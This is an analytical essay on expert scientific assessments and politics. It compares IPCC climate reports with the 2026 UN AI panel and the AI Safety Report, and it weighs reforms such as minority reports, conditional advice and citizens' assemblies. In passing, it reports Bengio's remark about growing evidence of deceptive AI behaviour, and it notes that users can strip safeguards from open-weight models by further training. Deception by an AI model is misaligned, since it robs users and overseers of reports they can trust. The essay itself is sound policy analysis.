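The IPCC's 1.5 °C report stirred people up, which suggests that expert consensus does not always close debate. Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, before the report came out, so the IPCC did not start the movement, but the report gave protesters numbers to use. In its pathways to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030, and campaigners turned this into a slogan about having twelve years left. When Thunberg appeared before a committee of the US Congress in 2019, she submitted the report in place of written testimony and asked the members to listen to the scientists.

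Myles Allen, who helped write the report, publicly objected to the slogan because nothing in the science makes 2030 a cliff edge. Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group, demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, about twenty-five years earlier than the report's pathways. Citizens were still arguing about goals, yet telling politicians to "unite behind the science" treats the goal as something science has supplied. A parliament could accept every finding in the report and still vote to share the burden differently or move more slowly, though it would have to answer for the consequences. The protesters made climate change more political while presenting their own demands as if they weren't political.

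The same problem arose in a Dutch court case. Urgenda, an environmental group, sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. The courts relied partly on the IPCC's 2007 assessment, in which one set of pathways had developed countries as a group cutting emissions to 25 to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25%. The state had argued that politicians should decide the size of the cut. The judges answered that human rights law sets a minimum that courts may enforce, while the government and parliament remain free to choose the measures.

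Critics could cite this case as an example of depoliticization, because a range that researchers had calculated for a group of countries, aiming at a particular concentration of greenhouse gases, became one country's legal minimum. But a citizens' group publicly used the range against its own government, and the judges had to give legal reasons for applying it. Voters who dislike the result can see who made the decision and why, which they could not do with a discount rate.

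### What hearing about a consensus does to people

Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested how expert agreement affects people who, unlike protesters and judges, have not chosen to read a report. Their experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), recruited 10,527 people online. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

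The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which compare the shift in the average answer with how much people's answers usually vary.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, with a margin of error that includes zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

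An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. For beliefs, the figure is 52 to 54%, only slightly above the 50% that would mean no effect. Adding the crisis figure did not help. The message worked better among people on the political right and people who trusted climate scientists less, perhaps because they had more to correct, so it did not increase political polarization.

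Defenders can fairly say that a statement of consensus gives people on different sides a more accurate picture of what scientists think. There is little support for the stronger hope that agreed facts will produce agreed policy, or for the fear that hearing about a consensus is enough to make people conform. Readers updated their view of the scientists but kept their opinions about what governments should do. The experiment is inconclusive, though. Reading one sentence on a screen is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the samples did not represent whole populations. A question about support for action also cannot detect whether somebody has stopped noticing that there is a choice. Finally, the experiment tested members of the public, while most of the critics' examples concern officials.

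### American objections to the AI panels

The United States opposed both AI assessments in the same month. Its Department of Commerce was listed as a backer of the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Report. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the new edition but declined to back it. Bengio and colleagues list 29 nations that nominated advisers, and China was among the supporters. The refusal had little practical effect, because no government has to approve the text.

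The reasons for the decision are unclear, and the department did not answer a journalist who asked about it. The administration may have disliked something in the report, or it may have been leaving international arrangements generally, as it had left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The second explanation fits better with what American officials were saying elsewhere, but nobody outside the government has seen the comments on the drafts, which could show whether there was a dispute about content.

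The United States publicly opposed the UN's AI panel. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, a summary of the February meeting, reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the forty members "with sovereignty in mind". The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and wanted the UN to stay out of technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) quotes the delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". Two Americans nonetheless sit on the panel, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer.

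Even some of the panel's supporters treated its credibility as not yet established. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained from the vote because of the Russian nominee, who, according to Ukraine's delegate, helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favor but asked the new members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

The panel had not met, so none of these governments was reacting to a finding, and the vote can't show whether shared facts bring rivals together. It does show how political the disagreement was. Lovelace talked about sovereignty and competition, and did not claim that the science was wrong or that the questions were technical.

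Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, offered something like a critique of depoliticization a week or so later at the AI summit in New Delhi. According to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*, he argued that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucratic control, and that the UN's Global Dialogue keeps up "a general atmosphere of fear". He added that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. The academic critics also suspect that talk of risk can conceal decisions about power, but they want to return those decisions to the public, while Kratsios concluded that there should be less international policy altogether. His conclusion is also a decision about power, since American companies lead the industry and would gain from it.

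*US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that the State Department's Jacob Helberg made a second argument for the administration in June 2026, when he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The UN Panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks, so Helberg could cite its findings about benefits as easily as his opponents could cite its findings about danger.

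Governments already had the Preliminary Report and the brief on the Hugging Face incident when the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Kratsios told the council the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He saw no reason to pause development, and advised other countries to legislate for their own people as Americans would for theirs. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation. China is not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

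This open disagreement about who should decide took place in the UN's most prominent forum, less than three months after a consensus report. It contradicts the prediction that the panel's report would shut down the argument. The defenders' prediction was not much more accurate, because the most powerful state in AI had access to the shared evidence and still took the same position as in February.

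### What governments took from the Preliminary Report

UN Secretary-General Guterres has come closest to confirming the critics' fear. He said the panel would help countries move "from philosophical debates to technical coordination", according to Digital Watch. Himmelstrand's complaint about politics becoming a technical discussion of unquestioned goals applies directly to this statement. Coordination matters more than philosophy for some questions in AI, such as how to test a model for cyberattack skills so that laboratories in different countries get the same result, but not for how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research.

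At the launch on 1 July, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The panel had described the evidence dilemma, but its rules forbade it to recommend a solution. Guterres, as a politician, was free to choose one. Listeners could easily mistake his conclusion for the panel's, especially since the executive summary mentions only the danger of waiting. But he also argued that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say "governments and people" will have, so he was using the report to ask for more political control.

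The co-chairs made similar remarks. According to The National, Ressa told reporters that the world could no longer claim ignorance and that the members had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Bengio was blunter about power, and ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes him as blaming "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" for largely dictating AI's speed and direction. He said this at the panel's most important public event, so the panel has not hidden the politics of its subject, although a delegate who had read only the executive summary might have been surprised by his emphasis.

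One small piece of evidence favors the defenders. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes Bengio's warning that scientists cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and his remark about growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior. The National, based in Abu Dhabi, carried much the same message that week. However, both outlets drew on what the panel and the UN had given the press, and publishing a warning does not show that anyone will act on it.

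The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The panel presented its report on the first morning. Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU on the second day. In the written version of his statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU says that the panel's findings had already made an important contribution. It also complains that "the political debate on AI is currently outpacing the empirical one" and says that governments were making decisions, or failing to make them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure.

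This is the linear model in diplomatic language, with an added demand for peer-reviewed evidence. The panel could not have met that demand because it relied on so many preprints. The EU names none of the panel's findings. It mentions many of the same dangers, including harm to children and attacks on power grids, but it could have written those passages without the report.

Other ministers made even less use of the panel's report. The UN's automatic transcript of that afternoon's plenary, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, shows Germany, the EU, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives and Rwanda speaking one after another. Only the EU cited the panel. Germany, which had helped to fund it, listed the OECD's principles, UNESCO's ethics recommendation and an ITU platform as the foundations of the discussion. Eight speakers are a small sample, and governments had a chance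 to respond to the panel directly the day before. Still, if the report had become the common starting point its defenders hoped for, more than one of the eight would probably have mentioned it.

The ministers' remarks were mostly political. Chad's minister objected that the development of AI rests in very few hands. Indonesia's minister wanted rules that leave room for national differences and called for "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries should get skills and computing power before anyone holds them to obligations. The Maldives' minister asked the leading nations to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". Iraq's minister wanted AI kept away from warfare, a subject the General Assembly had barred the panel from covering. That exclusion limits what the experts may write, but it evidently does not stop a government from bringing up weapons at the same event.

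Governments and other groups had different priorities before the report was published. During the consultations that began in January, organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). A minister could not determine which of these should come first from findings about how fast models improve. The South Centre (2026), an organization of developing countries, went to Geneva asking for financing and measurable progress.

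There was some common ground. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, a group that promotes human rights in the technology sector, finds the same worry in the panel's report and in the conversations at Geneva, that AI capabilities are improving faster than ways of managing the risks. The Dialogue's co-chairs reported four areas of emerging convergence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes two, which few governments would want to vote against: that AI holds promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks, and that unequal infrastructure, data and skills decide who benefits.

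The calm of the meeting is also weaker evidence of reduced conflict than it seems. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so no government had to accept or reject a sentence about the panel. Countries fought at Katowice because they all had to agree on whether to "welcome" or "note" a report. If the Assembly negotiates whether to welcome, note or act on one of the panel's reports, governments that listened politely to the presentation may object.

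### From assessment to law

Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, makes the defenders' case with an example from aviation. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argues that shared scientific foundations make durable action possible. She points to the UN agency that governments set up in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, after which flying became much safer.

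The aviation example fits Sarewitz's argument better than hers. Every government in 1944 already wanted planes not to crash, so engineers had an agreed aim. The 1944 conference failed to agree on which airlines could carry passengers between which countries, because that affected who would profit, and governments spent the following decades negotiating routes in pairs. In AI, measuring dangerous capabilities may resemble air safety, while access to computing power and control over the leading models look more like the dispute over routes.

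No treaty or national law appears to cite the UN Panel's Preliminary Report yet, but only three months have passed since publication, so this is no evidence against the panel. Climate assessments took much longer to build their record of influence on law. The AI Safety Report has had more time, and the best example of its influence on law is indirect. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, California's governor asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, used the AI Safety Report's three categories of risk. That September, the state adopted a law on advanced AI models that credits the expert group in its opening findings.

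A critic could be uneasy that a way of sorting risks passed from an international assessment to a state advisory report, and from there into the background of a statute, without any legislator having to vote on it. But legislators did vote on the part that matters most, the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither AI assessment had specified how severe a harm must be to deserve special treatment. The Californian legislators had to pick a figure themselves, so a voter who thinks 50 is too many can raise it with them.

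## How could an assessment keep political choices visible?

California's legislators could argue about the figure of 50 deaths because it was written in a bill. The political choices in an expert assessment are harder to find because they are spread across definitions, chapter headings and confidence terms. Reformers have proposed several ways to make these choices visible, but they disagree about who should do it. Candidates include the experts, governments and citizens chosen by lottery.

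### Publishing the minority's view

The simplest proposal is to publish dissenting views. The IPCC's rules already allow minority reports, though almost nobody writes one. In an essay that the climate scientist Judith Curry reposted on her blog in 2013, Hulme argued that the IPCC should help dissenters write them. He also passed on a suggestion by David Guston, who studies science policy, that expert panels should sometimes vote. Hulme thought a vote on the 2007 sea-level projections could have shown governments how many of the experts expected polar ice to add substantially to the rise. Instead, governments received a range that left out part of the ice's contribution.

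The 2024 interim edition of the AI Safety Report carried a dissent. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), Ireland's representative on the advisory panel recorded a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Recording the concern is better than leaving it out, but a minister can't do much with it. The phrase could mean that the representative doubted the evidence of harm, or accepted it and wanted more space for the benefits. Dissents would be far more useful if dissenters named the passage they objected to and gave a reason.

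The UN Panel could easily publish disagreement by printing beside each contested sentence the number of members who would not have signed it. A minister would read a 38 to 2 vote very differently from a 22 to 18 vote, but the panel's present disclaimer does not distinguish between them. Readers would learn more from names than from numbers, but publishing names could expose members to punishment by their governments or employers.

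Votes and minority reports record only what the members disagree about. If all forty members assume that faster economic growth is worth having, nobody will dissent, and a reader who disagrees will find no sign that the assumption could be disputed.

### Plural and conditional advice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, proposed a remedy that also covers assumptions the experts share. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in Nature, he argued that expert advice should be plural and conditional. Experts would present several reasonable interpretations of the evidence even-handedly, rather than a majority text with minority dissents, and state which assumptions, values or intentions each interpretation depends on.

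Stirling starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. He thinks expert committees mislead governments when they treat uncertainty as risk. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which gave tiny margins of error or none. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude, so a government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies, though an official who had read only one study would not have known this.

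The same evidence can also lead experts to different answers depending on whether they ask "Is this safe?" or "Is this worse than what we have now?" Researchers who measure only the marginal risk of a downloadable model are comparing it with what we have now, and a panel giving conditional advice would tell readers that.

Stirling's main precedent is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' different recommendations and explains why they differ. Despite this public disagreement, the committee is also a standard case of depoliticization. It has an advantage over an AI panel because its members argue about how to reach an inflation target that the government has set, while governments have set no target for AI.

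Britain also tried the approach in a 2003 scientific review of genetically modified crops, which openly discussed gaps in knowledge and differing views. The result was described as "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling, who took part, found that supporters and opponents of the crops worked together better because neither side had to win outright. But the review's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. When he wrote about the review, Britain had not repeated the experiment.

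A few years earlier, civil servants had told him that a similar study of his, funded by Unilever, would be "absolutely no use" in making policy. When he presented it to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she immediately liked having the alternatives laid out. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one minister and comes from the researcher's own account. The officials' reaction is easy to understand, though, because a minister given four answers has to explain why she picked one, and can't defend her decision just by pointing to the study as she could if it gave one definitive answer.

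### Widening the options and asking the public

Roger Pielke, who criticized the "scientization" of politics, describes a similar task for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An advocate tries to narrow a government's options to a preferred one, while an honest broker widens them or at least makes clear what they are. Pielke thinks this matters most when people's values conflict. If fifty people in a hall learn that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so a good forecast is nearly all they need. If they are debating abortion, science can't settle the matter, and an expert who claims it can is advocating a position without admitting it.

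Pielke's broker resembles Edenhofer's mapmaker but puts more emphasis on adding options that others have left out. A broker writing the Preliminary Report would have listed public ownership of the leading models, or a ban on certain systems, alongside the proposals for wider access to computing power. Where little research exists on an option, the entry could briefly state who proposes it and what nobody has yet estimated. No list can include every option, and deciding where to stop is a political choice. The panel could at least publish its rule for inclusion, for example that it considers any option a government has formally proposed. Governments could then add many bad ideas to the list, but readers would know which government had proposed each one.

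Other reformers want citizens' assemblies to consider the value questions. Organizers choose the members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject and vote. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's abortion law. Doctors explained the medical evidence, which did not settle what the law should be, and 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to the reason. The following year, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban.

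An AI panel could give a citizens' assembly its findings and a set of options, then publish the citizens' votes and reasons alongside them. The values in the report would then come from people chosen to resemble the public, and scientists who disagreed with those values could not quietly change them.

This would be difficult for the whole world. An assembly of 100 people would have about one member for every two countries. Politicians can also ignore the result. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", and his government then dropped or weakened many of them. Citizens also need to be briefed, and if the panel that briefs them has left out public ownership, they probably won't discuss it either.

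### Three conclusions from the same evidence

A minister might want to know whether companies should be free to publish powerful AI models. Researchers call a model open-weight when its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses these models in several parts of its Preliminary Report, and its main findings on them fit into a short list.

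- Users of an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Developers in poorer countries have adapted such models to predict crop yields and to read medical scans where patients are treated. Outsiders can also inspect and audit them.
- Users can remove the safeguards with further training. The developer cannot see what they do or step in, and nobody can recall the model. Offenders can train open models on images of child abuse, and small open models can be adapted to match the persuasiveness of leading ones.
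- The developer of a closed model has far more power to prevent misuse, though the panel calls even this "currently insufficient".
- Poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage.
- Nobody knows how much AI adds to the danger of a deliberately created pandemic.

A panel could follow this list with three conclusions, each beginning with the value it depends on.

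> If preventing severe and irreversible harm matters more than spreading the benefits quickly, the findings support keeping the weights of the most capable models private until independent testers have found them safe to publish. Clinics and farmers will wait longer for tools they could have adapted, and will depend on foreign companies in the meantime.

If people's control over the technology they rely on matters more than preventing misuse, the findings support letting companies publish model weights and spending public money on defences. Some people will then suffer harms that a developer could have prevented by keeping its model closed.

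> If nobody should have to bear a risk without a fair share of the benefits, the findings support publishing a powerful model only when the countries most exposed to its misuse can adapt it and defend themselves. Taxpayers in richer countries will have to help pay for this, and releases will be slower.

Readers can reject any of these conclusions without doubting the research. A minister who adopts the second has to tell parliament that independence is worth some misuse, and the opposition can answer that it isn't. The panel's own text gives them less to argue about. The panel wants the United Nations to help ensure that "the drive for open innovation is balanced against the need for harmonized safety benchmarks". Hardly any government would object to balance, and the sentence leaves out how much weight each side should get.

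Facts and values don't separate as neatly as the three conclusions suggest. Two people may both put preventing severe harm first and still disagree, because one of them expects criminals to get equally capable tools elsewhere within months. The panel offers no estimate of that. Each conclusion therefore needs a note on what would weaken it. A safeguard that survives further training could weaken the first, as could a closed model that proves unreliable. According to Tucker and colleagues, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide in June 2026, and the suspension lasted 18 days. A hospital abroad that relied on one of them would have had to manage without it. The incident doesn't show which value should come first, but it adds to the drawbacks of the first conclusion.

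Choosing three premises also leaves others out. A software developer might say that companies have a right to publish what they make, a view missing from all three. Some governments would object to the whole exercise, as American reviewers objected to the burning embers diagram, because they would see even a conditional conclusion as too close to advice. The panel could answer that it had recommended nothing, since it had not chosen among the premises.

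### What the UN Panel's critics ask for

Tucker and colleagues doubt that the panel has shown its independence, and they end their critique with five requests. They think that the panel can carry out the first three itself and that the last two need action from governments and the UN Secretariat.

| Request | What outsiders would be able to see |
|---|---|
| A published method | How members rank topics, assess evidence and treat minority positions, and how much agreement counts as consensus |
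| Records of the work | Meeting summaries, the evidence submitted, and replies to outside experts |
| Visible disagreement | Competing scientific positions, the basis for each, and how strong the evidence is |
| Better management of interests and funding | Members' declarations, donors' amounts and conditions, and a standing committee with rules for when a member must step aside |
| Structural separation | Pooled or ring-fenced funding instead of earmarked national donations, and a wall between the scientists and the secretariat |

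The third request would change the text most and comes closest to Stirling's plural advice. The British government asked for part of the first when it voted for the panel's members. The IPCC already does much of the second by publishing its drafts with the comments and replies. The panel could start on the fourth without waiting for governments, because members could publish their own declarations at any time.

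The fourth and fifth requests address improper influence rather than hidden values. Forty scientists with no conflicts of interest and clean funding could still rank loss of control above faulty welfare software without explaining why; only the first three requests would require an explanation.

Publishing a summary of every discussion could also lead some members to save their frankest remarks for private calls. A published list of the disputed passages, with the arguments on each side, would take less work, and readers would probably learn more from it than from the minutes of every meeting.

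### How much say should governments have?

Tucker and colleagues want more distance between the panel and governments, while others would give governments a larger role, provided that they exercise it in the open. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed such a design in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while diplomats were still negotiating the panel's mandate. The General Assembly would elect a council of forty states, which would approve the experts and vote on their annual report. Each passage of the experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, much as states attach reservations to treaties. The final report would also need a two-thirds vote, though the council would aim for consensus.

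In Berlin in 2014, a minority of governments could get the graphs of emissions by income group removed by withholding their agreement. Under the Oxford rules they would have needed 27 votes. Without those votes, the graphs would have stayed, and China or Saudi Arabia could have pointed out in a footnote that income groups leave out past emissions, so readers would have had both the data and a good objection to it.

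The weakness is that 27 states could also overrule the experts on a matter of fact, whereas the IPCC's authors can generally block a false statement. Morse and colleagues would allow footnotes from states, and from advisory councils of companies and civil society groups if the council is unanimous. They don't propose footnotes for experts who lose a vote. Adding them would be simple, and states might hesitate to rewrite a finding if a footnote recorded that the scientists disagreed.

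Their proposal is less helpful on the experts' own value judgements. They want the experts to include all credible positions on an issue, but they also want the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". They suggest that one working group could agree on a definition of risk and propose thresholds for it, but setting a threshold requires a value judgement about how much harm to tolerate.

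In a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the University of Oxford, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted, so they recommended two. Governments and scientists would write a broad UN report together over several years, roughly as the IPCC does. A separate international body, led by independent scientists, would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI.

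Pouget and colleagues also considered lighter forms of government involvement. Governments on the UN-backed biodiversity panel approve its summaries but usually scrutinize them less closely than IPCC delegates do. Governments on the UN committee on atomic radiation commission reports and review drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought the radiation model worked partly because the science is fairly stable and the committee does not address the technology's economic benefits, conditions that do not hold for AI.

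Governments set up a UN panel that publishes every year without their approval, and the AI Safety Report also continued. The world now has two fast, independent assessments of AI but no equivalent of the IPCC's government-approved summary. Pouget's *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* had warned that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, only one of eight consecutive speakers cited the panel's report, which gives this warning some support.

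Some reports have influenced policy without intergovernmental approval. Pouget and colleagues mention the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change that Britain commissioned. No assembly of governments approved it, yet the UN incorporated it into its own work. Approval also does little by itself to keep political choices visible. All the governments in Berlin approved a summary that hid their disagreements. The dissenting footnote is the more useful half of the Oxford design, and the UN could adopt it without giving any state a vote on the text.

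### Who profits from published disagreement?

An official record of dissent would have helped the tobacco and fossil fuel companies that used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. Even an essay arguing for publishing dissent can quickly reach people who have their own disputes with a scientific body. Curry reposted Hulme's essay shortly before she was due to testify to the US Congress, praising it and linking it to her own argument that seeking consensus biases climate science. She did nothing improper, but a minority chapter carrying the IPCC's name could be much more useful to a lobbyist.

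Hulme answers that suppressing dissent also helps opponents of climate policy. His example is the 2009 release of emails from the Climatic Research Unit, a British research centre. In his view, the emails showed no fundamental faking of data, but they did show a scientific culture closed to criticism and reluctant to share data. Opponents could then turn an argument about policy into one about whether scientists could be trusted. This is a fair point, though one scandal can't show that open dissent would have given them less to use.

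A company that sells access to a closed AI model gains when people fear open models, while a company that publishes its model weights gains when people doubt that open models are dangerous. An assessment should therefore print a panel member's minority statement beside the member's declared interests. Tucker and colleagues want both disclosures and visible disagreement, and without the disclosures companies could exploit the disagreement more easily.

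A vote of 38 to 2 could produce a headline about divided experts, but anyone can respond by citing the count. Conditional conclusions give people who want to spread doubt less material, since someone who rejects a conclusion has no need to attack the findings. A lobbyist could still quote the second conclusion about open-weight models and leave out its premise. Putting the premise and conclusion in the same sentence makes it harder to omit the premise by accident.

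Giving equal space to unequal evidence also misleads people. Stirling asks for "reasonable" interpretations and Morse and colleagues for "credible" positions, but someone has to decide which ones qualify. That is easy when the question is whether humans are warming the planet. Serious researchers disagree so widely about loss of control of AI that a panel would mislead readers more by presenting one view than by presenting several. But it would be absurd to present two sides on whether AI-generated abuse images are spreading. A panel has to decide question by question and explain how it decided. An honest broker faces a harder version of the problem, because listing an option can make it look feasible. The organizers of citizens' assemblies also face the problem when they choose speakers.

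Poorer states may have the strongest objection to these proposals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. An official in one of these countries who handles AI along with telephones and the post has no time to compare five positions and their premises. Small states also benefit in negotiations from a single text that large states have accepted, whereas plural advice lets a large state choose the interpretation it prefers. The Oxford footnotes have the same weakness, since a footnote from the United States or China could make the passage nearly useless to a small country. The council would also leave 153 of the UN's 193 members without a seat at any one time.

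Separating findings from conclusions partly addresses this problem. In the open-weight example, a small state could hold a large state to the single list of findings, and its own government could choose among the three short conclusions. Where experts dispute the findings themselves, the small state would still face several competing texts.

But a single text can also serve poorer states badly, as the IPCC's 43% figure did when governments meeting in Egypt adopted it without the caveat about global equity.
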